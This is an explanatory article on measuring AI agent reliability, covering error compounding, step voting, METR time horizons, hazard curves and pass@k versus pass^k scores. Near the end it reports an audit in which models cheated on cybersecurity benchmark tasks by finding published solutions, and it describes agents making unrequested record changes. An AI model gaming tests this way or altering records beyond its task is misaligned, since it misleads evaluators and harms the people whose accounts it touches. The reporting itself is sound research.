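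Errors seem to cluster more in some tasks than in others. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, 11 of 15 models were significantly more likely to fail one check if they failed another on tasks of nine steps or fewer. On tasks of 12 steps or more, the failures were close to independent. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

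### Recovering from errors

In the p^N model, every error is final, but an agent that notices a failed test can fix its code and carry on. If the agent repairs nine in ten errors, a 1 per cent error rate per step effectively falls to 0.1 per cent, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error entered at a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. The systems usually retried or made a new plan, which changed the next action but not the false belief behind it, and no response fully removed the error.

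Restoring the agent to a state saved just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. We can't use these runs to estimate how often agents recover, because Wang and colleagues studied only failures. An agent that fully repaired its error would often have succeeded, which would have excluded it from the sample. Wang and colleagues also relied on Claude to annotate the runs, with no measure of agreement between human annotators.

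A separate checker makes the arithmetic easier to follow. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a checker that catches a share q of failed steps, never spoils a correct one, and triggers one retry. If a step fails with probability e, and the retry of a caught failure fails with probability r, the remaining error rate is

e × (1 − q) + e × q × r

With e = 1 per cent, q = 0.8 and r = 0.2, 0.36 per cent of steps still fail, which gives a half-success length of 192 steps. If the cause of the first failure usually makes the retry fail too, so that r = 0.8, the length falls to 82 steps. Even if every retry succeeded, the checker would still miss errors in 0.2 per cent of steps, which would limit the length to 346 steps.

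*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives a similar limit for any number of retries. The guaranteed success rate for each step is the chance of getting an accepted result within the allowed attempts, multiplied by the chance that an accepted result is correct. More attempts raise only the first of these chances. If one accepted result in a thousand is wrong, a 50% chance of getting every step right can be guaranteed for at most 693 steps, even with unlimited retries.

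### Voting on each step

An evaluator or developer can also correct errors without a checker, by running each step several times and taking the majority answer. If each of three independent attempts fails with probability 0.01, the majority is wrong when at least two fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With three attempts at each step, the step error falls from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 to about 2,300 steps, a 34-fold increase for three times the work. Five attempts would raise it to about 70,000 steps.

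When several agents vote on a long task, the developer has to take the vote after every step. On a 200-step job, a single run succeeds 13 per cent of the time. If three agents each do the whole job, a majority of them is right only 5 per cent of the time. Having three agents vote on every step raises the job's success rate to 94 per cent.

The gain from majority voting depends on the attempts failing independently. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* uses a model in which, with some probability, a single result is copied to all the attempts, and otherwise they are independent. If copying happens on a tenth of steps, the majority error is 0.1 × 1 per cent plus 0.9 × 0.03 per cent, or about 0.13 per cent. The half-success length drops from 2,300 steps to about 550, and extra votes cannot raise it above 693. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) warns that agents built from the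 same model and prompt often share errors, which can outweigh the gain from voting.

Correlation between failures makes a chain of steps more likely to succeed, but it makes majority voting less reliable, because there is no correct majority when repeated attempts at one step fail together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves a theorem to this effect.

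### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to get a small model to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Even strong models of the time had failed with more than five or six disks when one model attempted the whole puzzle.

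They gave every move to a fresh call of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Each call received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p and all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the correct one wins with probability

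1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this probability to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for answers of normal length, a system that takes a single vote per move has practically no chance of finishing without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. They required a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

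The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows a little faster than the length of the task. This is true only if each call does very little. When one call covers several moves, the chance that its whole answer is right shrinks with each added move, so the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The conditions were favourable. Someone had already supplied the strategy and divided the job into moves. The positions of the disks contained everything a call needed, so no call included a history of earlier mistakes. The system could count votes by looking for identical answers, which wouldn't work for outputs such as paragraphs of a report. The correct move also had to be more likely than any wrong one at every step, because otherwise more voting would make a wrong answer more likely to win.

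The errors also had to be nearly independent, and at first they weren't quite. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence predicts. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the number of these moves by discarding answers that were longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair them. Long answers were a sign that the model had become confused, and about 10 per cent of them were wrong. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

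Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but they wanted to test whether a model could follow a known procedure for a very long time. Much agent work has no known procedure. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 42 per cent of the original errors were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Voting on each later step would not help if every voter was following the same bad plan. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to extend voting to the plan itself, by having some agents propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

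## Reading reliability from time-horizon curves

Multiplying step success rates requires knowing how many steps a job has, and most real jobs don't come divided into steps. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It summarises each agent by a time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a given chance of success, usually 50 per cent. Several researchers have tried to work out from these curves whether failures compound within a task.

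### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure.
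3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80 per cent.

If h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^b. When b = 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds. An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes then has odds of 2 to 1 on 30-minute tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on 15-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

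These lengths measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR uses a logarithmic scale because its tasks range from a few seconds to many hours. On an ordinary scale, the step from 1 minute to 10 would count the same as the step from 960 minutes to 969. The geometric mean suits this scale because it amounts to averaging the logarithms.

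The scale also makes the growth rate robust to one kind of error. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does such work every day. If every time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent, but accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error grows with task length, for example because METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

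Equal ratios of time also don't always mean equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time. It shows that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

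*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's results for November 2026. Time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. In January 2026, METR had estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months (131 days) for the period since 2023. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

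The longest horizons are uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most human times in the new set are estimates. In METR's January set, people had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on the older tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

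### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Its hazard rate is then constant, and

success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

This is the p^N model with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

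METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50 per cent success and 15 minutes for 80 per cent, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the constant-hazard model's prediction, given the noise, and preferred that model because it needs one parameter per agent instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

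People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which would imply 6 per cent at 12 hours, but their success rate there was above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting errors, or that the curve might combine people of different ability.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes:

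success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the overall time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

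The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The values of k and b are illustrative, since they weren't fitted to the November tasks.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 54 hours | Success at 108 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 25% | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 35% | 20% |
| METR's logistic curve, b = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 33% | 20% |

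For a fixed 50% horizon, a falling hazard makes the agent better at very long tasks and worse at short ones. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted METR's data only slightly better than the Weibull curve.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

METR's curve compares different tasks, each at a single length, so the hazard can fall along the curve without falling within any one task.

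Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10 per cent chance of failure in every hour, and half are hard, with a 50 per cent chance. The hazard is constant within every task.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average success | Prediction from a constant 30% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 24% |
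| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 6% |

The hazard does not fall over time on any task, but it appears to if the average column is read as the survival curve of a typical task. The apparent hazard is 30 per cent in the first hour, 24 per cent in the second and 11 per cent in the eighth. It falls because nearly all the successes at the longest length are on easy tasks, as in the previous section's mixture of easy and hard tasks. A Weibull curve drawn through the averages for one and eight hours has k = 0.70 and misses the other two averages by only about 3 percentage points.

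Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of constant hazards can exactly produce any logistic curve of METR's form with b at or below 1, and any Weibull curve with k at or below 1. The condition on b holds whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Even a hazard that rises within every task can produce the same curve if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. In Zhao's example, tasks with falling, constant and rising hazards all produce the same horizon curve. Hamilton's k below 1 is therefore a sound description of how success varies with length across METR's tasks, but it isn't evidence that agents get more reliable as they work.

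### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once helps to separate the explanations. In the example, the agent succeeds on two-hour tasks 53 per cent of the time. If these tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, two independent runs both succeed on 0.81² = 66 per cent of the easy tasks and 0.25² = 6 per cent of the hard ones, or 36 per cent on average. If the tasks are all alike and the hazard really falls within each one, both runs succeed 0.53² = 28 per cent of the time.

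The 36 per cent is also the success rate of a single run on four-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, getting through two hours twice is exactly as hard as getting through four hours once. Zhao generalises this to tasks that share a Weibull shape k but differ in difficulty:

chance that both runs succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t

A tester can therefore estimate k by finding how many times as long a task must be for one run to be as likely to succeed as two runs of the original task are to both succeed. The factor is 2 if the hazard is constant, 3.2 if k = 0.6, and 1.4 if k = 2.

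METR's data suggest that tasks of the same length differ a great deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs would all have had the same result on only 3 per cent of these tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. In 83 per cent of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. They calculated that only about 60 per cent would be unanimous if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length. (Even 60 per cent is high, because many tasks are so far below or above a model's horizon that the result is nearly certain.)

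Differences in difficulty would explain the extra agreement, but so would runs that aren't independent. For example, a model might give nearly the same answer every time, or a server fault might spoil a whole batch of runs. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear excess of agreement within batches. This is only weak evidence of independence, because the test would usually miss a modest correlation.

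Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to METR's data. None of the main analyses gave evidence of a falling hazard, but some gave evidence of a rising one for models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. When Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches, the 95 per cent interval for k was entirely above 1 for all five such models in METR's older data, and for three of the five with enough runs to test in its newer data. But when Zhao restricted the newer data to tasks that people had timed, this was true of none of the ten models. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the hazard is constant or rising.

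Even the rising estimates depend on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task drawn from the same range of difficulty. If long tasks are harder from their first minute, success falls faster with length, and the method wrongly counts this as a hazard that rises during the task. Zhao proves that one usually can't detect this error from results recorded only at the end of tasks. Whenever success falls with length, one can draw a single survival curve through the results, as if every short task were the beginning of a longer one.

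### Four experiments on tasks with a shared beginning

Zhao tested the prefix assumption in four experiments whose main analyses were preregistered. Each task gave a model a starting number and two lists. At every step, the model had to multiply the current value by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. The same 24 steps were either a whole task or the first half of a 48-step task. Each experiment used 100 new tasks, with eight runs at each length.

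In the first experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. The success rate also dropped in the other experiments.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Drop in runs with the shared steps right (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
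| Second, more random sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Second, recommended sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Third | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Fourth | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

In the second experiment, Qwen3-8B was run with recommended sampling. Of the runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8 per cent failed on steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4 per cent when it continued to step 48.

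In the third experiment, Zhao looked for the cause by giving the model long lists but asking for only the first 24 values. Longer lists alone lowered success by 11.5 points, while asking for more steps had no clear effect. The total drop was smaller because an added instruction seemed to help slightly. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists explained about half of the drop, and most of the rest appeared when Zhao asked for more steps. Some of its runs on the longest tasks gave no readable answer, but counting those as correct would still leave a drop of at least 22.8 points.

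The hazard also rose within runs. In the first experiment, the success rate on 48-step tasks was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second 24 steps had been no harder than the first 24. This comparison uses two checkpoints in the same runs, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to the level of a short task.

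Both effects were therefore present on this task, and results recorded only at the end would have combined them. In all five of Zhao's comparisons using Qwen3-8B, the hazard rose more steeply when estimated from final results than when estimated from steps within runs.

Zhao tested only two fairly small open models, and arithmetic with lists is very different from agent work. The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but they don't establish that it fails on METR's tasks. It plausibly does, since a week-long programming job often starts with more code to read than a one-hour job. Benchmark designers could test this by building short and long tasks with the same beginning and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

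### What a 50% horizon means for someone who needs 99 per cent

A 50% horizon is good for comparing agents on similar tasks and for tracking their progress. In METR's original results, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. But horizons that grow at the same rate can remain far apart.

The estimated 99% horizon depends mostly on the choice of curve. For the agent with a 27-hour horizon, the three curves give 99% horizons ranging from 1.4 to 23 minutes. In Ord's comparison of the two fitted curves, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible in advance, but calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

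METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 successes in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, but METR's January set had 228 tasks of all lengths. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't help much, since runs of the same task usually have the same result.

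METR adds that its choice of method and any broken tasks would affect a 99% horizon much more than a 50% one. If a faulty scoring program rejects every answer on 2 per cent of tasks at each length, no agent can score above 98 per cent, so the 99% horizon doesn't exist. The 50% horizon hardly changes, because an agent only has to succeed on 51 per cent of the working tasks to score 50 per cent overall.

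Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. Faisal reports a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated the horizon for 80% success on real work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave roughly 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may reflect different standards of success, since a program can check the answers to METR's main tasks. Still, a buyer who applied METR's horizons directly to office work could be wrong by more than the difference between the 50% and 80% horizons.

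A horizon also can't show which tasks an agent will get right. Two-hour jobs were close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, but a firm with a particular two-hour job might have found that GPT-5 nearly always did it or nearly always failed. The firm would have to test GPT-5 on that job many times, because an agent that fails 10% of the time still has a 53% chance of passing six runs out of six.

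## Summarising repeated runs of the same task

A firm that runs an agent many times on the same task can summarise the successes and failures by pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds; pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds; or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the three are p, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time then has a pass@8 of almost exactly 1 and a pass^8 of 0.43.

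### Estimating the three numbers

Suppose a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. The estimates are

- pass@1 = c / n
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If the agent passes three runs out of five, the runs form ten pairs. Three pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9. Benchmarks usually calculate these estimates for each task and take the arithmetic mean across tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, credit the pass@k formula to a 2021 paper on code-writing models and the pass^k formula to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service agents.

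These estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions of the test. Raising the observed success rate to the power k instead overestimates pass^k on average. For a task with a true success rate of 0.6, pass^2 is 0.36, but the square of the success rate observed over five runs averages 0.41. This shortcut also assumes that runs are independent. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) notes that runs are often linked but does not measure how strongly.

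### Which number fits which user

pass@k suits someone who can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can ask for eight versions of a function and keep one that passes.

With a less reliable check, pass@k is too optimistic. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 per cent of attempts, and the checker approves every good attempt but also a fifth of the bad ones. The first approved attempt is correct 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 88 per cent of the time, while pass@8 is 99.9 per cent. Pass@k also assumes that discarded attempts are harmless. If an agent refunds the wrong order on its first try, the shop loses money even if the second try succeeds.

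pass^k suits a customer who meets every attempt, such as a shop that has an agent reconcile the same accounts every night and doesn't check the result. A firm that serves many customers once each should use pass@1.

### Two agents with the same average

Agent A succeeds on 60 per cent of attempts at every task. Agent B succeeds on every attempt at 60 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest.

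| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| pass^8 | 0.017 | 0.6 |
| pass@8 | 0.999 | 0.6 |
| Geometric mean of task success rates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chance of solving eight random tasks, one attempt each | 0.017 | 0.017 |

For a single attempt at a random task, both agents have a variance of 0.24, but all of A's variance is between runs of the same task and all of B's is between tasks. With a reliable checker, retries bring A's success rate close to 100 per cent but don't improve B's. Without one, B is easier to work with, because the firm can learn which tasks it fails and give those to someone else. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and call an agent like B "far more manageable".

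The last row of the table shows a limitation of pass^k, which measures success on repeated attempts at one task. A customer with eight different tasks has a 1.7 per cent chance of eight successes with either agent, so B's high pass^8 does not help that customer.

### Why pass^k rewards spread across tasks

For two attempts the relationship is exact. Let p be the success rate on a task and v the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, which is the variance across runs. Since p² = p − p(1 − p), averaging over tasks gives

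pass^2 = pass@1 − v

pass@2 = pass@1 + v

Variation across runs of the same task lowers pass^2 and raises pass@2 by the same amount, v. Agents A and B both have a mean success rate of 0.6. Agent A has v = 0.24, so it scores 0.36 on pass^2 and 0.84 on pass@2. Agent B has v = 0, so it scores 0.6 on both.

The variance across runs and the variance across tasks add up to pass@1 × (1 − pass@1). If pass@1 is fixed, reducing one therefore increases the other, and a developer can raise pass^2 only by making the agent's success rate vary more across tasks.

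For larger k, pass^k also rises when success rates vary more across tasks around the same mean. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the curve of p^k bends upwards. Suppose A's success rate rises to 0.9 on half the tasks and falls to 0.3 on the other half. Its pass@1 is still 0.6, but its pass^8 rises from 0.017 to 0.215, nearly all of it from the stronger half. The curves of 1 − (1 − p)^k and log p bend downwards, so pass@8 falls from 0.999 to 0.971 and the geometric mean falls from 0.6 to 0.52.

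### ThinkingBox: similar averages, different reliability

Li and colleagues built ThinkingBox, a benchmark of 507 tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and changes a business's records, for example to refund an order or update an insurance claim. They ran 18 models 20 times on each task. The table gives percentages for six of the models.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times | Published pass^20 |
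|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 91.1 | 25.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 86.8 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 71.0 | 45.6 | 46.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 93.9 | 13.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 89.3 | 7.5 | 10.9 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra resembles agent B, while Kimi-K3 is closer to agent A. GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on 378 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 99. A business should prefer GPT-6 Astra if it can't check the work, and Kimi-K3 if it can check the work reliably and undo failed attempts.

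The geometric mean of task success rates also favours Kimi-K3. Every model failed some tasks in all 20 runs, so every geometric mean is zero unless the success rates are given a floor. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, GPT-6 Astra's 147 unsolved tasks multiply its geometric mean by 0.018, while Kimi-K3's 31 multiply its mean by 0.43. An evaluator who switched from pass^20 to the geometric mean on the grounds that both penalise variance would reverse the ranking of these two models.

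The last two columns differ because Li and colleagues mostly used the biased shortcut. They point out that the unbiased pass^20 is zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes, so it barely separates models on hard tasks. But the shortcut counts a task passed 19 times out of 20 as 0.36 of a task. For a task with a true success rate of 0.9, it averages 0.26, when the true pass^20 is 0.12. The shortcut raises Kimi-K3's score by about four points and GPT-6 Astra's by about one. Claude Opus 5's published figure matches its share of tasks passed all 20 times, so it almost certainly comes from the unbiased formula and isn't comparable with the others.

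### How strict grading affects repeated runs

ThinkingBox uses conjunctive grading, so each run's verdict is the product of a set of checks worth 0 or 1:

verdict = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

When every check is scored 0 or 1, the product, geometric mean and minimum are equal, while an arithmetic mean would give partial credit if only some checks passed. The main check compares the final database with the expected one. The agent can use any sequence of actions, but it fails if it omits a required change or makes an extra one. In 30 tasks, the grader also checks the agent's final message, for example to see whether it includes information the agent had to disclose.

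Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see what a weaker grader would have missed. In 81 per cent of them, the agent had called a tool that changes records and ended the conversation normally. In 43 per cent, it left a change nobody had asked for. Partial credit would be misleading here, because a correct refund doesn't make up for altering another customer's account.

The same strictness makes pass^20 sensitive to faults in the test. Li and colleagues count server errors as failures. If 1 per cent of runs hit such an error, an otherwise perfect agent would score only 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. The simulated customer is also a language model, and its wording varies from run to run. In an audit of its replies, two AI judges flagged 6.3 per cent for unsupported claims or contradictions, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. Some of the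 spread across runs may therefore come from the customer rather than the agent.

### Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

Switching off random sampling of the model's words doesn't make agents reliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that one desktop computer agent using GPT-5 solved about 78 per cent of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36 per cent in all ten. When the researchers switched off random sampling for three smaller models, pass^3 rose for two of them but fell from 0.22 to 0.17 for the third. All three still scored lower on pass^3 than on pass@1.

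Clearer instructions helped more consistently, raising pass^3 from 0.45 to 0.58 for GPT-5, from 0.61 to 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.36 to 0.38 for Kimi 2.5. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that switches between them across runs will look unreliable. But the researchers used the grading scripts to rewrite the instructions, so an ordinary user would probably gain less.

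Repeated runs of a task under identical conditions can also understate how much results will vary in practice. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's pass^3 from 0.61 to 0.56.

### Measuring reliability separately from success

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a success rate leaves out too much, and propose twelve measures of reliability in four groups. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of research and web-browsing tasks, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times.

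| Group | What the measures cover | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, types of action, order of actions and use of resources stay the same across runs | Agents choose similar actions but vary their order, and results are often inconsistent |
| Robustness | Success with faulty tools, altered data formats or reworded requests, relative to normal success | Most models cope with faults and new formats, but rewording still causes failures |
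| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Average confidence has become more accurate, but on GAIA agents are no better at telling which tasks they failed |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The measure of consistent results is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. This equals 1 − 4v, so it depends on the same variance as pass^2. Agent A scores 0.04 and agent B scores 1. An agent that fails every attempt also scores 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside a success rate. An agent that succeeds on 95 per cent of attempts can't score below 0.81, so the measure depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. Five runs per task are rather few, because agent A's estimated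 score would average 0.23 instead of 0.04.

Their overall score is the arithmetic mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because averaging it in would hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent. The safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It is one minus the product of the frequency of violations and their average severity, where low severity counts as 0.25 and high severity as 1. An agent that does serious harm in 1 per cent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that does minor harm in 4 per cent.

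Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months. Results for the newest models in ThinkingBox suggest that this may be changing. Of the tasks that each model solved at least once, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 25 per cent every time and Claude Opus 5 solved 60 per cent. The figure rose from 10 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 64 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, though progress between them was uneven, with 28 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 19 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. One benchmark of business tasks isn't enough to establish whether the wider pattern has changed.

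An agent needs to be more reliable when nobody reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews each result, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Reporting the best run

Some developers run a benchmark several times and publish the highest score. This favours agents whose scores vary more between runs, even when they are no better on average. Suppose agents A and B both average 60 on a benchmark of 100 tasks, but B scores 60 every time while A's scores have a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The best score is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for ten runs and 1.9 for twenty, so A's published score would be about 67.5 after ten runs and 69 after twenty. A weaker agent that succeeds on 55 per cent of attempts at every task would have a published score of almost 63 after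 ten runs, which is higher than B's.

Picking the best run separately for each task has a much larger effect, because it turns the score into pass@k. By that method, Kimi-K3 would lead GPT-6 Astra by 94 to 71 on ThinkingBox after 20 runs, although its pass@1 is slightly lower. Such a score is fair if the product itself makes 20 attempts and chooses one without seeing the answer key, and if the developer reports the cost of all 20. Otherwise users will get pass@1. (Some developers also train models to maximise pass@k.)

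Choosing the best attempt can also favour cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37 per cent of passes under normal instructions involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. Excluding these passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 to 26.1 per cent. If an agent solves a task honestly in 1 per cent of attempts and passes by cheating in 5 per cent, retrying until an attempt passes gives a cheated result five times out of six.

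### Rare harm over many runs

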